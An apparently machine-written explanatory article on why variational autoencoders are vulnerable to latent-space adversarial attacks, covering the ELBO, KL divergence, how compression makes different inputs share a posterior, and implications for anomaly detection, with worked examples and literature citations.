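# Why variational autoencoders are vulnerable to latent-space attacks: how different inputs come to share a posterior

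## Variational autoencoders and the attack on their latent codes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together. One turns data, such as an image, into a short list of numbers called a code, and the other turns the code back into data. Kingma and Welling introduced the design in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), and engineers have since used it and its descendants to compress and generate images.

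A latent-space attack slightly changes an input so that its code nearly matches the code of a different input that the attacker has chosen. "Latent" is a statistical term for a quantity that isn't observed directly, such as the code. An altered picture of a kitten still looks like a kitten, but the decoder turns its code into a picture of something else. Researchers published the first such attacks on VAEs in 2016.

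### How a VAE encodes and decodes

In the model, each data point x is generated in two steps. First, a code z is drawn from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior. This is usually a standard Gaussian, in which the numbers in the code are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Then a neural network, the decoder, maps z to a distribution over inputs, p(x|z), and x is drawn from that distribution. The decoder gives each pixel a probability of being white if the images are black and white, or gives each pixel value a Gaussian if they are in colour. The mean of the decoder's distribution is called the reconstruction.

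Encoding runs the other way: given x, which codes could have produced it? Bayes' rule answers with the exact posterior,

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x).

The denominator is an integral over all possible codes, and nobody can compute it when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore trained a second network, the encoder, to approximate the posterior. It takes x and returns a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each dimension j of the code. These define a Gaussian with independent dimensions, the approximate posterior q(z|x). To sample a code z, one draws standard Gaussian noise ε_j for each dimension and computes z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j.

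A VAE encodes every input with the same network weights. Older variational methods instead ran a separate optimisation for each data point to fit its approximate posterior, as *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains. Sharing weights makes encoding fast, but it also means that the approximate posterior for a new or altered image is whatever those weights compute, with no further step that compares it with the exact posterior for that image.

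### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability of the data under the model. Since p(x) is out of reach, training maximises a quantity that never exceeds it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where the expectation E runs over codes drawn from q(z|x), and training averages the whole expression over the training data. The first part is the reconstruction term. It is high when codes drawn for x lead the decoder to give x a high probability. The second part is the KL term, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q, KL(P ‖ Q) is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of P's density divided by Q's. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

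The ELBO is lower than log p(x) by exactly KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), the divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors. Raising the ELBO can therefore improve the model of the data, the encoder's approximation, or both.

For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior, Kingma and Welling gave the KL term in closed form:

KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1).

A code dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL term, because it matches the prior whatever x is. A dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 2.31 nats: 0.5 for the displaced mean and 1.81 for the narrowness. A narrow Gaussian in a particular place carries information about x, and the KL term penalizes that information.

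### The attack as an optimisation

The attacker leaves the trained networks as they are and changes only the input. Given an original x and a target x_target, the attacker looks for a perturbation d that solves

minimise over d: KL(q(z|x+d) ‖ q(z|x_target)) + C‖d‖,

with every pixel of x+d inside its valid range. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, proposed this form. They had first tried to push the decoder's output towards the target image and got only blurred reconstructions, so they turned to the code, the narrowest point of the network.

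In practice the attacker encodes the target once and stores its means and standard deviations. Each round of the search encodes the current x+d, computes the divergence from the stored values, follows the gradient back through the encoder to the pixels and adjusts d. For Gaussians with independent dimensions the divergence has a closed form too. Writing μ, σ for the altered input and m, s for the target, each dimension contributes

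log(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2s²) − ½.

Every round can run without the decoder, but computing the gradient requires the encoder's weights, so the attacker is usually assumed to have a copy of the model.

The constant C balances the two aims. A large C keeps the image close to x, while a small one lets the code reach the target but changes the image more visibly. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) used the same penalised form. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) instead set a hard limit, ‖d‖ ≤ δ, and minimised the divergence within it. The two forms differ little in substance, since any d that solves the penalised problem also solves the limited one with δ = ‖d‖.

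A search of this kind can stall, so its failure does not prove that no suitable d exists. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) traced weak results in related attacks to layers that shrink the gradient almost to zero as it passes back to the input. Correcting this produced stronger attacks on the same models, so some earlier measurements probably made autoencoders look safer than they were.

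Three neighbouring attacks differ from this one in what they aim at or where they intervene:

- An attack on the reconstruction, which Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, compared with the latent one, minimises the distance between the decoded image and the target image and leaves the code free to be anything that achieves this.
- An untargeted attack has no x_target and only pushes the code of x+d as far as it can from the code of x, within a limit on d.
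- Tampering with the code leaves the input alone and alters z on its way from encoder to decoder, as Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, did in their experiments.

### How close is close

The attack succeeds when two posteriors nearly coincide, so the choice of how to measure their difference matters. KL divergence is the natural choice for the optimisation because it has a formula and a gradient. However, as Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues noted, it is not a true distance, because KL(P ‖ Q) and KL(Q ‖ P) generally differ. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses the average of the two.

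Total variation distance is easier to interpret than KL divergence. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

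Suppose two inputs have Gaussian posteriors over a one-dimensional code, both with standard deviation 0.1 and with means 0.02 apart. Because the variances are equal, the KL divergence is the squared gap between the means divided by twice the variance, or 0.0004 / 0.02 = 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most 0.1. For Gaussians of equal variance, its exact value is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls within half the gap of zero, with the gap measured in standard deviations. The gap here is 0.2 standard deviations, so the total variation distance is the probability of falling between −0.1 and 0.1, which is about 0.08. If both inputs are equally likely, someone who knows the two posteriors and sees a single code can identify which input produced it at most 54% of the time.

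How well a code distinguishes two inputs depends on the gap between the posterior means relative to their standard deviations. If both standard deviations shrink to 0.001, the same gap of 0.02 becomes 20 standard deviations, the KL divergence rises to 200 nats, and a single code identifies its input almost with certainty. Small gaps also add up across dimensions. If the posteriors differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each of 20 dimensions, the KL divergence is 0.4 nats and the total variation is about 0.35, so a good guesser could identify the input more often than chance. An attacker therefore has to match the target on the scale of the encoder's noise in every dimension the encoder uses.

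When the variances differ, there is no simple exact formula for total variation distance. Devroye and colleagues gave closed-form expressions that are correct up to a constant factor. *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm that computes the distance to any desired relative accuracy.

### Why no later step can undo the match

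Any network after the encoder, such as a decoder or classifier, receives only z. If two inputs have the same posterior, their codes are drawn from the same distribution, so the network's outputs also follow the same distribution for both inputs. Training that network better cannot help, because z contains no information about which of the two inputs was encoded.

The data-processing inequality extends this to posteriors that agree only approximately. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) states that when two distributions pass through the same processing step, even a random one, the KL divergence between the results is no larger than the KL divergence between the originals. The same holds for total variation. In the worked example, for any classifier that reads one code and answers "cat" or "not cat", the probability of answering "cat" differs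 between the two inputs by at most 0.08.

The argument applies only to a system that no longer has the input, since one that still has x+d can compare it with the reconstruction and detect the mismatch. It also depends on the noise in the code. Many applications skip the random draw and pass on the mean μ, as Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) did in the main experiments of *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*. Two different means can in principle be distinguished however close they are, so the inequality then guarantees nothing. In practice, a decoder whose output varies slowly with z will still turn nearby means into similar images. Kos and colleagues found that drawing the code at random changed most of their attacked reconstructions only slightly.

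### Two facts that an attack combines

A successful attack shows two separate things about an encoder:

1. x+d looks like x, but the encoder gives it a very different posterior.
2. x+d looks unlike the target, but the encoder gives it nearly the target's posterior.

Sensitivity is how fast the code moves as the input changes, and overlap is when unlike inputs end up on the same codes. Either can occur without the other. Suppose an encoder reads two numbers and uses only the first as its mean, with constant variance. Inputs that differ only in the second number get the same posterior, but small changes to the input never move the code far. Now suppose an encoder reads one number and multiplies it by 1,000 to get its mean. Tiny changes to the input move the code far, but no two inputs share a mean, and an input whose posterior nearly matches the target's must be close to the target.

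*Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* measures attacks with a score of structural similarity between images. The altered input should score close to 1 against the original, and its reconstruction should score low against the original's reconstruction. In a targeted attack, the reconstruction must also score high against the target's. An untargeted attack is evidence only that similar inputs can receive very different codes, not that different inputs can share a code. Kuzina and colleagues illustrated an untargeted attack with a two-dimensional code, in which almost indistinguishable versions of one image landed in widely separated regions.

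### Who relies on the code

Compression is the clearest case. Kos and colleagues described a sender and a receiver who share a VAE and transmit only codes to save bandwidth. The attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, the sender transmits its code, and the receiver decodes a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. Encoding and decoding may also happen at different times, as when a surveillance system stores compressed video and analyses it later. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues imagined a contract that turns into a different contract in transmission. These scenarios were hypothetical, not recorded incidents. Researchers still study related designs in semantic communication, where devices send a learned code instead of the raw data. *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) describes an attacker who intercepts the code and rewrites it using an image generator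 guided by a text prompt, which is tampering in the sense above.

An anomaly detector that scores only the latent code will accept an abnormal input whose posterior matches that of a normal one. The same attack tends to make the input easier to detect if the detector measures the VAE's reconstruction error, because the code decodes into something that does not resemble the input.

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux work inside the code space of an autoencoder. The generator learns to remove noise from codes, and the decoder turns the finished code into a picture (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026, *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*). Some detectors of AI-generated images pass a picture through the same autoencoder and classify it as generated if it comes back almost unchanged. Demchenko and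 colleagues ran an untargeted latent attack on the autoencoders, changing each pixel value by at most 10 parts in 255. The reconstruction error of generated pictures rose, and the performance of all three detectors they tested fell substantially. This is evidence that autoencoders in current use are sensitive to such attacks, but it does not show that an attacker can steer their codes to a chosen target. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) likewise finds that adversarial perturbations distort the codes of Stable Diffusion's VAE, and proposes further training against them.

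Classifiers that use the encoder's latent codes inherit its errors. Kuzina and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the codes and counted how many inputs kept their predicted class under attack. Willetts and colleagues noted that some defences place a VAE in front of a classifier to protect it from adversarial inputs, and that such a defence is only as reliable as the VAE's encoding.

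## Why compression makes different inputs share a posterior

Two inputs share a posterior when the encoder returns the same means and variances for both. Consider a VAE for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with a 20-dimensional code. Its encoder takes 784 numbers and returns 40, a mean and a variance for each code dimension. A continuous function from 784 dimensions to 40 always maps some different inputs to the same output. Encoder networks are continuous, so no choice of weights or training method can eliminate sharing.

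### How many inputs share a posterior

A hiking map shows the same thing in fewer dimensions. Each point has two coordinates and one altitude, and the points at an altitude of 500 metres usually form a line. A level set is the set of inputs at which a function takes one particular value, so this contour line is a level set of the altitude. Holding an independent output fixed removes one dimension. Two coordinates minus one altitude leaves a line, and 784 pixels minus 40 outputs leaves a set of dimension 744. At a typical image, the pixels can therefore vary in 744 independent ways while the posterior stays exactly the same.

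The encoder Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's mean with respect to the input, makes "typical" precise. Here it has 20 rows and 784 columns. Adding 20 rows for the variances gives a matrix J, and a small change d to the pixels changes the outputs by approximately Jd. The null space of J contains every d for which Jd = 0, so moving in these directions leaves all 40 outputs unchanged to first order. Its dimension is 784 minus the rank of J, which is the number of linearly independent rows. The null space is flat and the level set usually curves, so the two agree only close to the starting image.

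Near an image, the level set has dimension 744 if the encoder has continuous derivatives there and J has rank 40. If the rank is lower, the dimension can be smaller or larger. For example, both derivatives of x² + y² are zero at the origin, so the null space of its Jacobian there is the whole plane, but the function equals zero only at the origin. In contrast, an encoder that gives ten of its code dimensions the same mean and variance for every input has a Jacobian of rank at most 20, and its level sets typically have dimension 764 or more.

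Many encoders use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) describes how such a network divides its input space into flat-sided regions called polytopes and applies a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) within each. If the encoder's last layer returns means and log-variances, a step along the null space of a region's matrix leaves them exactly unchanged until it crosses into another region. Replacing negative numbers with zero can merge further inputs, and *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) shows that the set of inputs that produce a given output of one ReLU layer can be empty, a single point or a whole region.

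Because digital images take only finitely many values, counting can show that some of them share a posterior. With 256 levels per pixel, there are 2^6272 possible 784-pixel images. Forty encoder outputs stored as 32-bit numbers have at most 2^1280 combinations, so at least one posterior is shared by 2^4992 or more images. In pure black and white there are only 2^784 images, so counting doesn't guarantee that any two share a posterior. Even when some images must share one, a particular image may not share its posterior with any other image in the valid pixel range. For example, if an encoder returned only the total brightness, no other image would have the same output as the all-black image.

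Inputs in the same level set can differ substantially. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied image classifiers rather than VAEs, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet). They could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations.

However, the dimension count covers all possible arrangements of pixels, most of which look like static. Training images occupy a small part of that space. If they all lay on a flat 20-dimensional surface, a 20-dimensional code could give each of them its own posterior, and compression would force them to share posteriors only with images off that surface.

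### A case with an exact solution

In a linear VAE every quantity has a formula. The decoder's mean is a matrix W times the code, plus a constant vector b, and every coordinate of the input has the same noise variance v:

p(x|z) = N(Wz + b, vI).

Here N(m, S) is a Gaussian with mean m and covariance S, and I is the identity matrix. Together with a standard Gaussian prior, this decoder forms a model called probabilistic PCA, after principal component analysis (PCA), a method that summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. Its exact posterior is

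p(z|x) = N(M⁻¹Wᵀ(x − b), vM⁻¹), where M = WᵀW + vI.

The encoder is also linear. Its mean is a matrix times x − b, and its covariance is the same for every input. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proved that this encoder returns the exact posterior at the global maximum of the ELBO. If different inputs still share a posterior there, approximation error is not the cause.

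The input enters the posterior only through Wᵀ(x − b). Suppose a vector u is perpendicular to every column of W, so that Wᵀu = 0. Adding u to x then changes neither the mean nor the covariance. The reason lies in the squared distance between the input and the decoder's mean, which determines the input's probability under each code:

‖x + u − b − Wz‖² = ‖x − b − Wz‖² + 2u·(x − b) + ‖u‖².

The last two terms do not contain z, so adding u multiplies the input's probability by the same factor under every code. This factor cancels when Bayes' rule divides by p(x).

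Now take data with three uncorrelated coordinates, each with mean 0, and variances 4, 1 and 0, so the third coordinate is 0 in every training example. Let the code have two dimensions. These can capture all the variation in the data, so training would shrink the decoder variance v to zero unless we fix it, here at 0.25. In the best decoder, each column of W points along a direction in which the data vary, and its squared length is that direction's variance minus v. The lengths are √3.75 ≈ 1.936 along x1 and √0.75 ≈ 0.866 along x2. A direction with variance of v or less gets no column.

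M is then a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The posterior means are (1.936/4)x1 = 0.484 x1 and 0.866 x2, and the posterior variances are 0.25/4 = 0.0625 and 0.25/1 = 0.25. None of these depends on x3, so (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 10) have exactly the same posterior.

Their likelihoods differ greatly. Averaged over all codes, the model's distribution for the data is Gaussian with covariance WWᵀ + vI, which here has variances 4, 1 and 0.25. The third variance is 0.25 rather than 0 because the decoder adds noise to every coordinate. Moving x3 from 0 to 10 lowers the log-likelihood by 10²/(2 × 0.25) = 200 nats. The table also includes another improbable input, (20, 0, 0), for comparison.

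| Input | Posterior means | Reconstruction from the means | Distance from input to reconstruction | KL term (nats) | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.48, 0.87 | (0.94, 0.75, 0) | 0.26 | 1.7 | −3.4 |
| (1, 1, 10) | 0.48, 0.87 | (0.94, 0.75, 0) | 10.0 | 1.7 | −203.4 |
| (20, 0, 0) | 9.68, 0 | (18.75, 0, 0) | 1.25 | 48.1 | −52.8 |

The KL term is the same for the first two inputs because it depends only on the posterior. The whole difference of 200 nats is in the reconstruction term.

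### When sharing is correct inference

The encoder in this example correctly returns the same posterior for (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 10). In the model, x3 is pure noise, independent of the code. A value of 10 is 20 standard deviations from the mean of that noise, but it is equally improbable under every code, so by Bayes' rule it does not change the posterior.

Different inputs can still share a posterior when the decoder has less noise. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) showed that as v goes to zero in the linear model, encoding and then decoding becomes a projection, which moves each input to the nearest point that the decoder can produce. In the example, (1, 1, 10) comes back as (1, 1, 0), and further rounds of encoding and decoding leave it there. The posteriors of the two inputs become very narrow but still coincide.

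Discarding a direction can also be useful. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues relied on this to predict robot collisions in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018). They expected a VAE encoder to filter out features that vary little in training, such as the colour of the ceiling, and the decoder to fill in familiar values. Their system encodes a camera image, decodes several sampled codes, and passes the resulting images to the collision predictor. In their experiments, this improved four existing prediction methods on unfamiliar scenes. They also warned that the encoder may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, and offered no formal guarantee.

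How much of this carries over to a nonlinear decoder depends on the decoder's mean output, g(z). If the noise variance is constant, adding u to an input leaves the exact posterior unchanged only when u·g(z) has the same value for every code z. For example, if the decoder always makes a corner pixel black, that pixel gives no information about the code, so changing it alone leaves the posterior unchanged.

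Some decoders discard no direction in this sense. Suppose the code has one dimension and the decoder's mean is (z, z², z³). No non-zero u keeps u·g(z) constant, so any two different inputs have different exact posteriors. But the encoder has to reduce three coordinates to one mean and one variance, which forces some inputs to share an approximate posterior even though their exact posteriors differ. In a deep VAE, some of the sharing may be correct inference and some may result from summarising every posterior with a few Gaussian parameters. Counting dimensions is not enough to tell how much comes from each.

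### Improbable inputs with ordinary codes

A posterior always has a total probability of 1, however small p(x) is. It ranks the codes that could have produced an input but doesn't show whether any of them explains the input well. An anomaly can therefore have the same posterior as a normal input, as (1, 1, 10) does.

Medical imaging provides a close parallel. *Unsupervised Detection of Lesions in Brain MRI using constrained adversarial auto-encoders* (2018) examined autoencoders that match their codes to a prior, a family that includes VAEs. In a plot of the codes, brain scans with lesions were indistinguishable from healthy scans. The proposed detector uses this by subtracting the reconstruction from the scan and marking where they differ, which works only if the reconstruction leaves the lesion out.

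Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, used VAEs to encode out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training data, and measured how probable the codes were under the prior. They gave handwritten digits to a VAE trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), and house numbers (SVHN) to one trained on photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). If unfamiliar images produced unusual codes, those codes would lie further from the centre of the prior than the codes for familiar images. Li and colleagues did not find this in either case, and the codes for unfamiliar images may even have matched the prior better.

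This is weaker than two inputs sharing a posterior. In the same work, a two-dimensional plot showed the codes of clothing and digits in clearly separate groups. The digits' codes were ordinary under the prior but differed from those of clothes. Comparing a new code with the aggregate posterior, the average of the posteriors over the training data, can therefore reveal a difference that a comparison with the prior misses. Li and colleagues used this in their detector by replacing the prior with a learned approximation to the aggregate posterior.

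The likelihood does not reliably flag unusual inputs either, despite the gap of 200 nats in the linear example. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that VAEs and two other kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs like those in their training data. *The Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoders* (Floto, Kremer and Nica, 2021) reports the same problem in VAEs trained on FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10, which gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than their own training data. Deep VAEs can thus lose information about how unusual an input is when they encode it, and can also misjudge how unusual it is when they have the whole input.

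Experiments with anomaly detectors give mixed results on whether the code or the reconstruction is better for detecting anomalies. Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space metrics for Complex-Valued VAE out-of-distribution detection under radar clutter*, trained VAEs on background radar echoes and tested how well several scores detected targets at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A score based on the KL divergence between a signal's posterior and a Gaussian fitted to the background codes did worst in every setting. Reconstruction error did best on synthetic data. On real echoes from the sea, it did much worse for targets with no Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion towards or away from the radar. For those targets, a score that measured a code's distance from the background codes, allowing for their spread, did better. The comparison is confounded by code size,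 since the VAE for reconstruction error had 12 code dimensions and the one for the code-based scores had 32.

*InFeR* (2025), a study of robot navigation, found the opposite. A KL score detected unfamiliar camera images better than reconstruction error did, even though both scores used the same VAE weights. *InFeR* suggests this is because reconstructed images contain more irrelevant detail than codes do. *Anomaly detection through latent space restoration using vector-quantized variational autoencoders* (2020) had already cited results in which the KL term was the better anomaly score.

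The linear example suggests why neither score is best in every case. The input (1, 1, 10) is abnormal in a direction that the code discards, so its KL term is ordinary but its reconstruction is far off. The input (20, 0, 0) is abnormal in a direction that the code keeps, so its KL term is large but its reconstruction is only 1.25 away. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that PCA and linear autoencoders without noise can perfectly reconstruct inputs at any distance from the training data, provided the inputs lie along the retained directions. It reports similar failures in nonlinear autoencoders and concludes from experiments that distances and densities in the code space do not always catch anomalies, because adversarial anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data.

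Besides compression, encoder error may also explain why anomalies get ordinary codes in deep VAEs. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that part of the problem is that a single trained encoder produces confident but wrong posteriors for unfamiliar inputs. The exact posterior might then be quite different from the one the encoder returns. Most of the detection experiments measured only the encoder's output, so they cannot show how often an anomaly's ordinary code is correct.

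### Why a matching input may be far away

Compression guarantees that many inputs share posteriors, but the inputs that share a given target's posterior may all be far from the attacker's starting image. In the linear example, each set of inputs that share a posterior is a line parallel to the x3 axis. Changing x3 does not help an attacker who starts from (1, 1, 0) and wants the posterior of (3, 1, 0), because the first posterior mean depends only on x1.

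Having 744 free dimensions does not change this. An encoder could copy the first 40 pixels of an image into its 40 outputs and ignore the other 744. Its level sets would have the dimension computed above, but an image could match a target only if its first 40 pixels were replaced with the target's. If the original and target differ greatly in those pixels, every matching input would be visibly altered.

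## What the KL term constrains and what it leaves free

Compression makes some inputs share a posterior however the model is trained. Training determines which posteriors the encoder gives to the training inputs, and the KL term is the part of the objective that acts on those posteriors directly. It limits how far each posterior departs from the prior, one input at a time, but does not measure how far two posteriors are from each other. Engineers often credit the KL term with keeping codes orderly, which is a broader claim than the formula supports. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, for example, attributes smooth sampling and interpolation in recent image generators to the well-structured latent space that KL regularisation encourages.

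### What each part of the formula limits

In closed form, the KL term for one input is

½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1).

The part that depends on the variance, σ² − log σ² − 1, is never negative. Half the squared length of the mean is therefore at most the KL term, or

‖μ‖² ≤ 2 KL.

The KL term keeps posterior means only loosely near the origin. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, an ordinary VAE with 128 code dimensions had an average KL term of 15.1 nats on FashionMNIST. An input with that KL term can have a mean up to 5.5 from the origin, so the means of two such inputs can be 11 apart, which is 11 standard deviations if both posteriors keep the prior's variance.

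The variance part is zero at a standard deviation of 1 and grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero, so the encoder always leaves some noise in the code. However, the penalty grows only logarithmically, by about 2.3 nats per dimension for each tenfold reduction in the standard deviation. The penalty is 1.81 nats at a standard deviation of 0.1, 4.11 at 0.01 and 6.41 at 0.001.

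The gain in the reconstruction term can easily outweigh the increase in the KL term from reducing noise in the code. For example, suppose a Gaussian decoder for 784 pixels also learns its noise variance. If the squared reconstruction errors shrink in proportion, cutting that variance by a factor of 100 adds ½ log 100, or about 2.3 nats, per pixel, which is roughly 1,800 nats per image. If this requires the noise in all 20 dimensions of the code to have a standard deviation ten times smaller, the KL term rises by only 46 nats. With a fixed decoder variance, this gain is not available, so the amount of noise left in the code depends heavily on the decoder.

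### No term compares two inputs

Training averages the KL term over the data, and each contribution contains the mean and variances of a single input. Suppose two inputs have posteriors over a one-dimensional code, both with standard deviation 0.1 and with means of size 2. The KL term for each is

½ (4 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) = 3.81 nats.

The KL term depends on the mean only through its square, so the mean's sign makes no difference. The term is 3.81 nats per input whether both means are +2 or one is +2 and the other −2. In the first case, the posteriors are identical and the divergence between them is 0. In the second, the means are 40 standard deviations apart and the divergence is 4² / (2 × 0.01) = 800 nats.

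Shuffling the posteriors among the inputs of a training set leaves the average KL term unchanged, even if near-identical photographs end up with distant codes and unrelated photographs with neighbouring ones. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proves that, with a standard Gaussian prior, rotating all the codes and adjusting the decoder to match leaves the whole training objective unchanged.

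Only the reconstruction term favors separating inputs. When both means are +2, the decoder must give both inputs the same output distribution, whereas means of +2 and −2 let it reconstruct each input separately. How much this improves reconstruction depends on how much the inputs differ, which determines which training inputs the objective merges. Both terms are averages over the training data, so neither is evaluated on an attacker's altered image.

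### A small KL term forces posteriors together

The KL term does constrain pairs of inputs indirectly, by pulling every posterior towards the same prior. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between a posterior and the prior is at most √(KL/2). Total variation also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two posteriors is at most the sum of their distances from the prior:

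TV(q(z|x), q(z|x′)) ≤ √(KL(x)/2) + √(KL(x′)/2).

With KL terms of 0.02 nats each, every square root is 0.1, so the total variation distance between the two posteriors is at most 0.2. The bound is reasonably tight here, since posteriors with standard deviation 1 and means of +0.2 and −0.2 have KL terms of 0.02 nats and a total variation distance of 0.16. Kuzina and colleagues used the same two inequalities to bound how far an attacked code remains from the original after their defence has corrected it.

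Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information once both KL terms reach 0.5 nats. The KL terms of useful VAEs are far larger. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, the average KL was still 3.9 nats when the KL term had ten times its usual weight. At that value, two posteriors with standard deviation 1 can have means 5.6 apart and hardly overlap.

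When the KL term is near zero, a condition known as posterior collapse, every input's posterior is almost the same as the prior, and the code contains almost no information about the input. An attacker's input therefore already has nearly the same posterior as the target, but the attacker gains little because the decoder cannot reproduce the target from it.

Collapse can occur even at the maximum of the ELBO. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) generated data from a hidden binary variable, with noise that left 0.5 nats of information about it in each observation. A VAE with a very flexible decoder learned the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its average KL term was 0.0002 nats, and dozens of random initialisations gave essentially the same result. When they trained the same model towards a KL term of 0.5, it reached 0.4999 and recovered the two hidden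 classes. A decoder that can model the data without the code achieves as high an ELBO as one that uses the code, so maximising the ELBO does not favour using it.

Zhao, Song and Ermon (2019), in *InfoVAE*, found the same on MNIST digits. Their decoder predicted each pixel from both the code and the earlier pixels. Under the ordinary ELBO, a classifier given the codes did no better than random guessing.

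### Splitting the average KL term

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, showed that the average KL term is the sum of two quantities with different meanings. For N training inputs it is

(1/N) Σ_n ∫ q(z|x_n) log [q(z|x_n) / p(z)] dz.

Write q(z) for the aggregate posterior. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm gives

log [q(z|x_n) / p(z)] = log [q(z|x_n) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / p(z)].

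Now average both parts over inputs and codes. The second part depends on n only through the posterior that generates the codes, and the average of these posteriors is q(z), so it becomes KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). The first becomes the average divergence of each posterior from the aggregate posterior. This is the mutual information I(n; z), the average amount that one code reveals about which training input produced it. Hence

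average KL term = I(n; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The mutual information is zero if all posteriors are identical and reaches its maximum, log N, if every code identifies its input with certainty. Because the second part is never negative, the average KL term is an upper limit on the information in the code. At 15.1 nats, a code could in principle identify one of about 3.6 million equally likely inputs, and at 3.9 nats one of about 49.

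In the worked example, two identical posteriors give a mutual information of 0, so all 3.81 nats are divergence from the prior. With means of +2 and −2, the input can be identified from its code almost with certainty, so the mutual information is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The remaining 3.11 nats are divergence from the prior (the parts don't add up to 3.81 because of rounding). This divergence is smaller than with identical posteriors because the aggregate posterior has a peak on each side of the origin, which brings it closer to the prior. The table adds two more cases in which the inputs share a posterior.

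| Posteriors of the two inputs | Average KL term (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Divergence of the aggregate posterior from the prior (nats) | Divergence between the two posteriors (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means +2 and +2, standard deviation 0.1 | 3.81 | 0 | 3.81 | 0 |
| Means +2 and −2, standard deviation 0.1 | 3.81 | 0.69 | 3.11 | 800 |
| Means 0 and 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 1.81 | 0 | 1.81 | 0 |
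| Means 0 and 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hoffman and Johnson estimated both parts for VAEs trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images, for which the maximum mutual information is 11.00 nats.

| Code dimensions | Average KL term (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Divergence of the aggregate posterior from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
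| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

With two dimensions, the mutual information is 3.8 nats below its maximum, so a code leaves, on average, as much uncertainty about which image produced it as a choice among 45 equally likely images. With 10 or 20 dimensions, that number falls below two. Hoffman and Johnson concluded that the posteriors of training images do not overlap significantly in the larger codes. They also expected the KL term's pressure towards overlap to be weak compared with the reconstruction term.

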